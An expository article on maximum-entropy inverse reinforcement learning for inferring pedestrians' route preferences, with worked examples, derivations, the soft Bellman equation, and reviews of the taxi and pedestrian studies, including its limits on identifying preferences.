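# Inferring pedestrians' preferences from the routes they walk: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its rationality assumption

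## What does it mean to recover a walker's preferences from a route?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives every step a number for how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with a programmer writing the reward function and a computer searching for behaviour that scores well on it.

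A city planner might infer walkers' preferences to learn whether trees or wider pavements change where people walk, and by how much. In artificial intelligence, if a machine could infer people's aims from their behaviour, programmers would not have to specify those aims correctly in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, discuss the method as one way of aligning machines with human values, and they find a gap in it that also matters for pedestrians. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed one of the best-known versions and tried it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Other researchers have since applied it, or mathematically similar methods, to pedestrians.

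### A walk as a series of decisions

A modeller first turns the streets into a graph, with corners as nodes and the stretches of street between them as arcs. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) describes route choice on such a graph as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making one decision after another. It has states (where the walker is), actions (which street to take next), a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what can happen next depends only on the present state and the action taken there, not on how the walker got there. On a street network the process is deterministic, because a walker who goes down Mill Lane always comes out at its far end. The destination is an absorbing state, where the walker stays and receives zero reward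 from then on, so the trip is over.

The modeller has some choice in what counts as a state. Ziebart and colleagues used road segments as states and the turns between them as actions, giving over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions for Pittsburgh. This keeps track of which street the traveller is coming from, so the model can assign a weight to a left turn or to crossing the road. Pedestrian networks tend to be much smaller. The one in *Global path preference and local response* (2023), a mile square around Kannai station in Yokohama, has 724 nodes and 2,398 links.

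The reward is usually a weighted sum of features. A *feature* is a measured property of a segment or turn, such as its length or whether it has a crosswalk or visible greenery. A *weight* is the number by which the model multiplies that feature, negative if walkers dislike it and positive if they like it. The reward of a segment is the sum of its weighted features, and the reward of a route is the sum of its segments' rewards. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights stay the same whatever the destination, so a researcher can pool thousands of trips to different places to estimate one set of weights.

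One ingredient is still missing, because a reward alone does not move anybody. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, with all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases inside it. The tidiest planner is exact optimisation. It works backwards from the destination $d$: the value of standing at corner $i$ is

$$V(i) = \max_j \,[\, r_{ij} + V(j) \,], \qquad V(d) = 0,$$

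where $r_{ij}$ is the reward for walking from corner $i$ to a neighbouring corner $j$. The walker at each corner takes the street that attains the maximum. But a tourist who follows the crowd also has a planner in this sense, and so does a commuter who has taken the same streets since 2009 without once thinking about it.

The reward and the planner together produce routes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the routes, so the researcher has to assume a model of the planner.

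### One hundred walks

Suppose 100 people walk from the same station to the same office, and there are three sensible ways to go.

| Route | Length | Crosswalks | Green stretch | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 m | 0 | 0 m | 20 |
| B | 300 m | 2 | 0 m | 50 |
| C | 500 m | 0 | 300 m | 30 |

A natural interpretation of these counts is that most people want to arrive quickly, some will go out of their way for trees, and a few dislike crossings enough to walk an extra 100 m. This may well be right, but trying to derive it from the counts is instructive.

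Measure length and greenery in hundreds of metres, and write $\theta_L$, $\theta_X$ and $\theta_G$ for the weights on length, crosswalks and greenery. The three rewards are then

$$R_A = 4\theta_L, \qquad R_B = 3\theta_L + 2\theta_X, \qquad R_C = 5\theta_L + 3\theta_G.$$

If all the walkers share the same weights and always take the best route, the three routes must be equally good, because somebody took each of them. If 100 m of walking counts as −1, a crosswalk must then count as −1/2, the same as 50 m of walking, and 100 m of greenery as +1/3, which gives every route a reward of −4. We learn little from these weights. The tie doesn't explain why 50 people took B and only 20 took A. The routes would also tie if all the signs were flipped, so that the walkers enjoyed distance and crossings and disliked trees, or if every weight were zero.

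The all-zero reward is a persistent problem in this field because it makes every route optimal and therefore fits any set of walks. Ziebart and colleagues mention it as one of many degenerate solutions. Sometimes it is the only solution. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that when the data are noisy, there may be no informative reward that makes all the observed routes optimal. In the example, if a single person had taken a bare 600 m street with no crosswalk and no trees, the weight on length would have to be zero, and so would the other two weights.

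Exact optimisation with shared weights therefore doesn't fit these data, but it can be relaxed in several ways that all produce the same counts of 20, 50 and 30 for routes A, B and C. The walkers may share their weights but err at random, with better routes attracting more people. In that case B is the best route, C is second and A is the worst. Ziebart and colleagues took this approach and also assumed that a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Alternatively, the walkers may make no errors but have different preferences, with fifty caring only about distance, thirty loving trees and twenty unable to stand crossings. Or half of them may set off down whichever street points most directly at the office, which is the start of B, without ever comparing the routes. B's popularity would then reflect the street layout, and any crosswalk weight calculated from it would not measure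 the walkers' preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. Take any behaviour and any reward function you like; there is always a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, since one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the reward is. Nobody believes in such a planner, but there are less silly rivals. If a reward and a planner fit the walks, then so does the same reward with its signs reversed, together with a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. More data would not help. In their set-up the observer already knows exactly what the person does in every situation, and still cannot tell. The assumption about the planner has to come from somewhere other than the routes. (It does not settle everything when it comes, either: Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that perfect information about optimal behaviour still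 fails to single out one reward.)

### Three standards of success

So it matters what a researcher means by saying that the method "works". *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how people model routes and daily activities, argues that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences, and that each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The review's scheme has finer divisions, but three standards matter most for pedestrians.

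**Predicting held-out routes** is the easiest standard to meet. The researcher sets some walks aside, estimates the weights from the rest, and checks the model's predictions against the walks set aside. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, using a fifth of the usable trips for training and 7,403 trips for testing. On average, the route their model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, the best result among the methods they compared. However, a model that assumed drivers just want the fastest route, with no learned preferences, scored 72.4%. Most of the overlap comes from the shape of the road network and people's need to reach a destination, so a good score is only weak evidence for any particular weight. Tran and colleagues also warn that if the researcher splits the trips at random, the same traveller and destination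 can appear in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score.

In the three-route example, this standard is very easy to meet. The numbers 20, 50 and 30 alone would predict the next hundred walks very well, but they don't describe any preferences.

**Predicting routes after the network changes** is harder. If the city rebuilds the junctions so that route B no longer has any crosswalks, the slip of paper is useless, but a reward function still gives a prediction. If crossings were keeping people off B, some of the walkers on A and C should switch to it. If instead people use B because it starts in the right direction, few will switch. To test a model against this standard, the researcher fits it to routes walked on the old streets, predicts the new routes without refitting, and compares the predictions with the routes people take after the change.

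A reward can pass the first test perfectly and fail this one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example in which the reward for each choice is the logarithm of the probability that people make it. Under the exponential assumption, this reward reproduces their behaviour exactly. For the hundred walks, it would be log 0.2 for setting off on A, log 0.5 for B and log 0.3 for C, and zero afterwards. Crosswalks do not appear in this reward, so removing them changes none of its predictions. Even if a model correctly predicts walks through the rebuilt junctions, that is some evidence for its crosswalk weight but hardly any for its greenery weight. Such tests are also scarce. Tran and colleagues found little evidence on either real interventions or transfer from one network to another.

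The third standard is **recovering the reward itself**, which means that the method should return the weights the walkers actually have. Checking this directly requires knowing the true weights, which is possible only with simulated walkers. The researcher picks the weights, generates walks from them and sees whether the method recovers the same weights from those walks. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, ran a test of this kind on a method related to the maximum-entropy one and recovered the true values wherever the estimation started. The test is a useful check on the algorithm, but it can't show whether real people plan their routes as the method assumes, because the simulated travellers were programmed to do so.

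We can't check inferred preferences directly against a real pedestrian's true ones, because we don't know the true ones. Interventions help, and Tran and colleagues also count them as evidence about recovery, but one detour can have many causes. They list six for a driver who avoids a toll road, including a school deadline, missing information and a gap in the GPS record, and warn that a flexible enough reward can fit all of them. Similarly, someone who takes route C may like trees, may be pushing a pram and avoiding the crossings on B, may never have heard of B, or may be stopping at a bakery on the way. In each case the model may give greenery a positive weight and still predict her walks quite well, at least until the real reason changes, for example because the bakery closes.

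### Why pedestrians?

Walking routes are a relatively easy test case for inferring preferences. The streets are on a map, researchers can measure most of the obvious features, and GPS shows where a trip began and ended. Researchers can also work out which other routes the walker could have taken, but they can't list the alternatives for most human decisions, such as choosing a career. Psychologists and transport researchers have separately studied how people find their way, so researchers can compare the assumed planner with those findings.

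In other respects, preferences are harder to recover from walking than from driving. Drivers mostly want the quickest route, but pedestrians may prefer a scenic, safe or well-paved one, as *An Example of Complex Pedestrian Route Choice* (2010) points out. Pedestrians can also leave the graph and cut across a lawn or a car park. The same paper describes a place where the alternatives were nearly symmetrical, yet almost all pedestrians chose the same one, so small differences that no modeller thought to measure can evidently matter a lot.

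A GPS trace also doesn't show why someone was out walking. Suzuki (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Human Movement Prediction*, argued that researchers should not pool data from people walking to the office with data from people walking to a nightclub, since the first group will probably take the shortest path and the second may wander. Suzuki avoided the problem by generating 400 artificial walks that were shortest paths between random points. With real traces, the researcher has to find out the purpose of each walk or guess it, and a guess that mixes the two groups will produce weights that don't describe the preferences of either.

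In the model above, walkers know about the trees on route C before they set out and take them into account from the first corner. *Global path preference and local response* starts from a different hypothesis, that pedestrians notice how a street looks when they reach it and respond on the spot. If so, some of the thirty people on route C turned down a street because they saw trees on it from the corner, without having planned a green walk.

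## How does the method turn walked routes into weights?

To estimate how much the trees on route C matter to walkers, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses surprisingly little of the data. The hundred walks in the example were 380 m long on average, with one crosswalk and 90 m of greenery, and a researcher who has written down those three averages can throw the individual walks away. (On a real map she also has to keep each trip's origin and destination.)

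### Choosing the least committed prediction

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed working from averages like these. They looked for behaviour whose average feature totals matched those of the behaviour they wanted a machine to imitate. But many patterns of behaviour share the same averages. Suppose the researcher has measured only length. The average is 380 m if 80 people take A and 20 take B, but also if 60 take B and 40 take C.

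Ziebart and colleagues chose between such patterns with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i .$$

Entropy is zero if one route is certain and largest if all routes are equally likely. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the researcher chooses the distribution with the most entropy among those with the right averages. If only length has to match, that distribution puts 32% on A, 44% on B and 24% on C. The 80–20–0 split also matches the average length of 380 m, but it rules out C, which the average gives no reason to do.

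Another, more practical argument for maximum entropy uses log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the route somebody took. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest losses. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proved in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that, for a more general version of the method, the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss. In the length-only example, the 32–44–24 prediction has an average loss of 1.07 per walk, whichever of the 380 m patterns is true. Predicting 80–20–0 gives an average loss of only 0.50 if that pattern is true, but an infinite loss as soon as one person takes C.

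### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential form follows from this choice. Write $\mathbf f_i$ for the feature totals of route $i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf f}$ for the observed averages. The task is to maximise $H$ subject to $\sum_i P_i \mathbf f_i = \tilde{\mathbf f}$ and $\sum_i P_i = 1$. The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total, and to set the derivative with respect to each $P_i$ to zero:

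$$-\log P_i - 1 + \theta\cdot \mathbf f_i + \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for $P_i$ gives

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot \mathbf f_i}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_j e^{\theta\cdot \mathbf f_j}.$$

The product $\theta\cdot\mathbf f_i$ is a weighted sum of features, like the route rewards $R_A$, $R_B$ and $R_C$ earlier. The *partition function* $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible routes. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

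The weights first appear as multipliers, one for each average that the model has to match. Interpreting them as somebody's preferences is a further step. Gleave and Toyer (2022) work through the full derivation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider us "(somewhat) justified" in reading the multipliers as reward weights because the resulting equations closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

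The assumption that people choose routes according to this formula is called *soft optimality*. The probability of a route rises exponentially with its total reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route about 2.72 times as likely relative to each of the others.

### Fitting the hundred walks

A computer finds the weights by starting from a guess and correcting it. Take −1 per 100 m of walking, −0.5 per crosswalk and +0.5 per 100 m of greenery. Then

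$$R_A = -4, \qquad R_B = -3 - 1 = -4, \qquad R_C = -5 + 1.5 = -3.5 .$$

The exponentials are 0.0183, 0.0183 and 0.0302, which add up to $Z = 0.0668$. Dividing each by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45. The overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. If all three weights were ten times as large, 99% of walkers would choose C, and if they were a tenth as large, 34% would. As the weights grow, choices therefore go from nearly random to nearly optimal. Some versions of the model represent this with a separate noise scale, or temperature, that divides every reward.

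The real shares were 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, so the guess needs correcting. The average log-probability of the observed walks, and its gradient (the direction in which to move the weights to raise it fastest), are

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde{\mathbf f} - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde{\mathbf f} - \sum_i P_i\,\mathbf f_i .$$

The gradient is the observed feature averages minus the averages expected under the model. It is zero when the two match, so the weights that make the observed walks most probable are the same ones that maximising entropy gives.

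| Feature | Average in the hundred walks | Average in the model | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (100 m) | 3.80 | 4.18 | −0.38 |
| Crosswalks | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 |
| Greenery (100 m) | 0.90 | 1.36 | −0.46 |

People in the model walk 418 m on average, which is too far, so the negative gradient for length moves that weight below −1 and makes distance deter them more. They also use too few crosswalks, so the positive gradient moves the crosswalk weight up from −0.5 towards zero, because −0.5 overstated how much people mind crossing the road. The model puts 45% of people on route C, but only 30% went that way, so the average greenery in the model is too high and the greenery weight comes down.

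Moving each weight by a fifth of its gradient gives −1.08, −0.41 and +0.41, with probabilities of 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34. After many small steps, the probabilities settle at the observed 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, with weights of −1.18, −0.13 and +0.53. The greenery weight ends up higher than it started, although the first step lowered it. C is the longest route, so once distance counts for more, greenery must also count for more if the model is to match C's thirty walkers. A gradient's sign shows only which way to move a weight from its current value while the other weights stay fixed.

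With these final weights, a crosswalk lowers a route's reward as much as 11 m of walking. Exact optimisation gave 50 m for the same hundred walks because it required the three routes to have equal rewards. Under soft optimality, people walk B more often than A only if B has a higher reward, so a crosswalk must be equivalent to less than 50 m of walking whenever the weight on length is negative. The exact figure depends on the starting guess, because three routes are too few to determine three weights.

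The computer cannot get stuck on weights that are only better than nearby ones. The term $\theta\cdot\tilde{\mathbf f}$ in $L(\theta)$ is linear in the weights. The second derivative of $\log Z$ is the covariance matrix of the features across routes, and since variances are never negative, $\log Z$ curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. $L$ is therefore shaped like a single hill, possibly with a flat ridge along the top, and minimising $-L$ is a convex problem. However, $L$ may keep rising without ever reaching a maximum. If all hundred people had taken B, the computer could keep enlarging the weights forever, bringing B's probability ever closer to one. Researchers usually prevent this with a small penalty on large weights, and the optimiser that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

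### Adding up routes without listing them

Adding up the exponentials for three routes is easy, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the trip, and no computer can list them all on a city map. Instead, the method computes the sum one corner at a time. Zimmermann and Frejinger trace this idea to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971.

Change the map slightly, so that A and C leave the station along the same bare 100 m street and divide at a corner $k$. For the exact planner, the value of standing at a corner was the reward of the best way on. The soft version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum:

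$$V(i) = \log \sum_j e^{\,r_{ij} + V(j)}, \qquad V(d) = 0 .$$

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. From $k$, the rest of A is worth −3 and the rest of C is worth −2.5, so $V(k) = \log(e^{-3} + e^{-2.5}) = -2.03$. This is higher than the value of either route alone because each route adds a positive term to the sum. At the station, taking the shared street to $k$ is worth $-1 - 2.03 = -3.03$ and B is worth −4, so $V = -2.71$. Its exponential is 0.0668, the same partition function as before.

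This calculation, from the destination back to the origin, is the *backward pass* of the algorithm. It also yields the probability of taking each street at each corner:

$$P(j \mid i) = e^{\,r_{ij} + V(j) - V(i)} .$$

At the station, the probability is 0.726 for the shared street and 0.274 for B. At $k$, it is 0.378 for A and 0.622 for C.

The *forward pass* then goes from the origin to the destination. Of 100 imaginary walkers at the station, 72.6 take the shared street and 27.4 take B. At $k$, the 72.6 divide into 27.4 on A and 45.2 on C. The algorithm multiplies the expected traffic on each street by the street's features and adds up the results to get the expected averages for the gradient. It then corrects the weights and runs both passes again, until the averages match.

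Ziebart and colleagues ran both passes for a large fixed number of steps to approximate walks of any length. The sum over these walks must be finite, which rewarding loops can prevent. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the existing algorithms and implementations and found that they computed the expected traffic only approximately. Their exact algorithm learned better rewards in experiments, and its running time grows only linearly with the length of the longest recorded route. Some of the error in published weights may therefore come from approximate computation rather than from pedestrians' behaviour.

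### The same model in transport research

To find the probability of a whole route, multiply the probabilities of its turns. For C, that is 0.726 × 0.622 = 0.452, the figure from the direct calculation. The corner $k$ drops out because $V(k)$ enters with a plus sign in the choice at the station and with a minus sign in the choice at $k$. The same happens at every corner in between, so for any route from origin $o$

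$$\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t) = e^{\,R - V(o)} = \frac{e^{R}}{Z} .$$

Each route has the same probability whether someone draws it whole at the station or chooses street by street using these soft values.

Transport researchers reached the same formula independently. In *recursive logit*, which Fosgerau and colleagues introduced in 2013, a traveller at each corner gives every outgoing street a total, made up of the street's reward, the value of the corner beyond it and a random term. She takes the street with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a type I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the street probabilities are exactly those above, and the average of her highest total is the log-sum in the soft Bellman equation. Zimmermann and Frejinger state that the 2008 model is equivalent to recursive logit. Tran and colleagues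 list the conditions for this equivalence: later streets count as much as earlier ones, a chosen street always leads to the same next corner, rewards add up along the route, and the traveller is sure to arrive eventually.

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) points out that the two communities compute the values differently. Ziebart and colleagues computed them iteratively. Users of recursive logit take the exponential of both sides of the soft Bellman equation. With $z_i = e^{V(i)}$, this gives the linear equations $z_i = \sum_j e^{r_{ij}} z_j$, which a computer can solve directly.

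A similar-looking model gives different answers. Some earlier methods also made the choice at each corner exponential, but they used the reward of the *best* route beyond each street and ignored the others. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, with one path splitting off at the start and the other two separating later. The earlier model gives 50% to the path that splits off and 25% to each of the others, and the percentages change for the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third in both directions. (Whether two routes that are nearly the same should count as two full alternatives is another question.)

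All this assumes that streets are predictable. Suppose instead that a short cut passes over a level crossing. Its reward is −2 if the barrier is up and −8 if it is down, and the two are equally likely. The safe way round has a reward of −4. The short cut's average reward is −5, so a sensible model should predict that most people go round. The approximation in the 2008 paper averages the exponentials, $\log(\tfrac12 e^{-2} + \tfrac12 e^{-8}) = -2.69$, and predicts that 79% of walkers take the short cut, almost as if they could choose to find the barrier up. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy of a whole route includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, counts only the randomness of each choice given what the walker knows at the time. It uses the plain average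 of −5 and predicts that 27% take the short cut. The two methods agree on an ordinary street map.

### Why do people with the same weights take different routes?

At the starting weights, C is the best route, but the model still predicts that 55% of people will take A or B. This has three common explanations.

In Jaynes's sense of entropy, the probabilities describe only what the researcher doesn't know, so soft optimality is not a claim about how people think. Each of the hundred people may have had a definite reason for choosing their route. The researcher has only the three averages, and uses the exponential distribution to match them while assuming as little else as possible.

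Economists usually say that the walker sees things the researcher has not measured, such as a puddle or a friend across the street. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) defend this view for drivers in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that drivers don't pick their streets by chance. They model each driver as choosing optimally, with an error term for features only the driver knows, and prove that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this model. Rawat and Rust likewise describe the economic models as ones in which the person always takes the best action, but the choice looks random to an observer with less information.

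Another possible explanation is that people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. Gleave and Toyer take this view, describing a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, so that the method can treat poor choices as random slips. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a better motivation from Matejka and McKay, who showed in 2015 that the same exponential formula results if learning about the options takes effort and people decide sensibly how much to learn. However, that result covers a single choice, and a walk is a series of choices.

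Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, list both hidden information and intrinsically random decisions as sources of uncertainty, and use one model for both. This is mathematically possible because adding an entropy bonus to the reward is equivalent to making the reward random, as Mai and Jaillet (2020) proved in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that the entropy methods of machine learning and the hidden-shock methods of economics belong to one class of optimisation problems, with a common form of objective and gradient. A researcher therefore cannot determine from the recorded routes which explanation is right.

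But the explanations lead to different advice. Suppose the city wants to close route A. With the starting weights, at which one unit of reward is worth 100 m of walking, the model predicts that 38% of people will then take B and 62% will take C, whether they respond to hidden factors or make mistakes.

If the cause is hidden factors, closing A does harm, because the people who took it had good reasons to do so that day. The average walker's expected total, which is $V$ at the station, falls from −2.71 to −3.03, equivalent to walking an extra 32 m. If the cause is mistakes, closing A does some good, because nobody can now take it when C would have been better. The average reward rises from −3.77 to −3.69, equivalent to walking 9 m less. If the probabilities only summarise the researcher's ignorance, she has no grounds even for the 38–62 split, because the averages she matched came from a map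 that included A.

The explanations also lead to different predictions about signposts. Signposts should make choices less random if people are making mistakes because they don't know the way, but should have little effect if everyone already knows the streets and is avoiding puddles. Tran and colleagues warn more generally that different interpretations of entropy imply different counterfactuals, or predictions of what would happen if something changed. If a transport study reports only a weight for greenery and a good fit, readers can't tell which interpretation the researchers hold.

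### The taxi study

The first large test of the method used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Ziebart and colleagues collected the traces over twelve weeks in the 2000s, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used around 1,850 of the remaining trips to estimate the weights and 7,403 for the test.

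The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road, in each speed class and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The researchers converted the learned weights into seconds of driving. They also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes with many short streets. To save time and limit loops, they compared each trip with a fixed set of reasonably good routes rather than every possible route, so the model they tested was a simplified version of the one they derived.

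| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Exponential in the best route beyond each turn | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method requires weights that make the observed routes better than all others by a clear margin, which is difficult when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy outperformed each alternative by a statistically significant amount, but the difference was only 1.5 percentage points over the other exponential model, compared with 6.4 over the fastest-route model. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning weights for the roads and turns, and the exact form of the choice model did little to improve prediction of the likeliest route. The form had a larger effect on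 the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, maximum entropy made a typical test trip nearly three times as probable as the other exponential model did.

The researchers also used the probabilities to guess a driver's destination during the trip. If a taxi is heading west, the eastern suburbs become less likely destinations, because few sensible routes to them begin that way. In later work, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. Their predicted routes then matched 82.6% of the distance driven, compared with 72.5% for predictions based on travel time alone.

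The study is now mainly of historical interest. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning uses Google Maps data on 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters. A reward function that large is no longer a short list of weights that one can read as seconds per turn. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood calculation still works when the reward isn't a weighted sum, and seems to do well in practice, but can no longer be justified as the way of matching averages that assumes the least.

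### Equal performance under any weights

For the ordinary weighted sum, there is a guarantee that comes from Abbeel and Ng. Suppose that people's true reward is a weighted sum of the measured features, with true weights $w$ that we do not know. Their average reward is then $w\cdot\tilde{\mathbf f}$, which depends on their behaviour only through the feature averages. If the model's averages are $\mathbf f_\theta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

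$$\left| w\cdot \mathbf f_\theta - w\cdot\tilde{\mathbf f} \right| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert \, \lVert \mathbf f_\theta - \tilde{\mathbf f} \rVert .$$

Once the averages match, the right-hand side is zero. A delivery robot that picks its routes from the fitted model will then do exactly as well as the pedestrians by their own standards, even if its programmer doesn't know those standards.

The guarantee ensures good imitation, but not that the method has recovered the true weights. If the true weights are −1, −0.5 and +0.5, the people and the robot both average −3.85 per trip. If every sign is reversed, so that people like distance and crossings and dislike trees, both average +3.85. Because the argument holds for every $w$, it cannot identify the right one. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged in 2004 that their guarantees depend on matching the feature averages, not on recovering the true reward.

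Even the guarantee about imitation depends on which features the researcher measured. The 32–44–24 distribution matched the length of the hundred walks perfectly, but it passes only 72 m of greenery on average, while the walkers passed 90 m. If the walkers care about trees, a robot using this distribution will do worse than they did. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest amount that unmeasured features can add to the reward at any one place, so leaving out a slight liking for shop windows makes the robot only slightly worse.

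The guarantee also assumes that everybody shares the same $w$. If thirty of the hundred love trees and twenty can't stand crossings, the robot will match the group's averages but suit neither the thirty nor the twenty, and it will send half of the tree-lovers' parcels down route B. The guarantee applies only to the streets where people walked, so once the city rebuilds the junctions on B, the researcher's predictions depend on the weights being right.

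## What has the method found when applied to pedestrians?

Most pedestrian studies come from robotics, where researchers learn people's preference weights to keep a machine out of their way. A delivery robot in a corridor has to predict where the person ahead will be in three seconds, whatever her reason for going there. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how far the predicted positions were from the real ones. Fewer studies deal with whole walks through a city, where weights on crosswalks or trees would be useful to a planner.

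### Rooms, pavements and junctions

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) were the first to apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to pedestrians, in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. They learned a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, from features of the surroundings. A robot could then use the resulting predictions of where people would walk to plan paths that balance reaching its goal quickly with not disturbing people, and the researchers reported a measurable improvement. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) tested a pedestrian model on weeks of recorded indoor movement.

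In the 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues also claim that costs learned from features generalise to physical changes in the surroundings and even to entirely different places. If somebody moves a desk, a program that only counts how often people cross each patch of floor will keep predicting a curve around the desk's old position. A program that has learned a cost for walking close to furniture will apply that cost around the new position. Testing the claim requires recording walks after the move.

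Earlier that year, Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, had fitted a closely related model to people walking around an office. This model considers only the best route onward from each point, not all of them. A laser tracker recorded the walks, and the researchers divided the floor into cells 15 cm across. They used 20 tracks for training and 20 for testing. The features of a cell were whether it contained an object and several blurred versions of the obstacle map, which roughly indicate how close the obstacles are. A second version of the model also included the angles between a person's current step and the previous ones, and it gave the test tracks a clearly higher probability.

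The angles help because the state in the simpler model is only a position. Without the person's heading, the model can't distinguish carrying straight on from turning round. The state could include the recent past instead, but this soon requires much more computation. On the Pittsburgh road map, Ratliff and colleagues counted about 316,000 states with one road segment of history and 23 million with five. The angle weights probably reflect the physical awkwardness of turning sharply at walking speed more than people's preferences.

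*Activity Forecasting* applies the same family of methods to pedestrians in real outdoor images, with physical attributes of the scene as features. It compares its method with a purely geometric approach, which sorts paths by which side of each obstacle they pass. The geometric approach treats two paths that pass a parked car on the same side as equivalent, even if one follows the sidewalk and the other the middle of the road. With a feature for sidewalks, the paper's model can represent a preference between the two.

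The best evidence that learned rewards carry over to a new place comes from *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018). The study used inverse reinforcement learning to infer pedestrians' intentions and predict their movements at three intersections. It compared this method with an algorithm that learned typical movement patterns at the same intersection where it was tested. The new method was more accurate by a statistically significant margin, even when it had trained at a different intersection. This is a harder test than predicting held-out walks from the same place. However, intersections differ in many ways at once, so a successful transfer supports the weights as a whole but can't show that any particular weight is right.

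### City streets

Suzuki compared the maximum-entropy method with space syntax, a family of measures that predict how many people use each street from the layout of the map alone. Suzuki used the measure called local integration, which scores a street by how closely it connects to others within two steps. Suzuki trained the maximum-entropy model on 300 of the 400 computer-generated walks and tested both approaches on the remaining 100. The model's predicted traffic on each street had a correlation of 0.49 with the test traffic, compared with 0.45 for local integration.

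Suzuki concluded that the method captures human movement in the city better than space syntax does, but the walkers in the study were artificial. The advantage is also small, given that the method had trained on 300 walks of the same kind and local integration needs none. Testing recovery requires artificial walkers, and Suzuki knew that these ones minimised only distance. The study could therefore have checked whether the learned weights agreed, but unfortunately it reports only the correlation.

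*Enhancing Pedestrian Route Choice Models through Maximum-Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Li's project at Peking University, adds "individual covariates" to the reward. An individual covariate is a characteristic of the walker, such as age, rather than of the street. Including them means that people with different tastes no longer have to share one set of weights. The published code includes a version of the model that uses only the built environment, so readers can measure how much the covariates add. It also includes two competing models from transport research, recursive logit and path-size logit. Path-size logit works from a list of candidate routes and penalizes those that overlap.

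The code tests the models' predictions by measuring the probability they give to real choices and how closely predicted tracks resemble recorded ones. For privacy reasons, Li released only a small, encrypted set of the walks, which makes it hard for others to re-estimate the rewards. If older walkers had a different estimated reward from younger ones, the cause could be different preferences or better knowledge of the streets.

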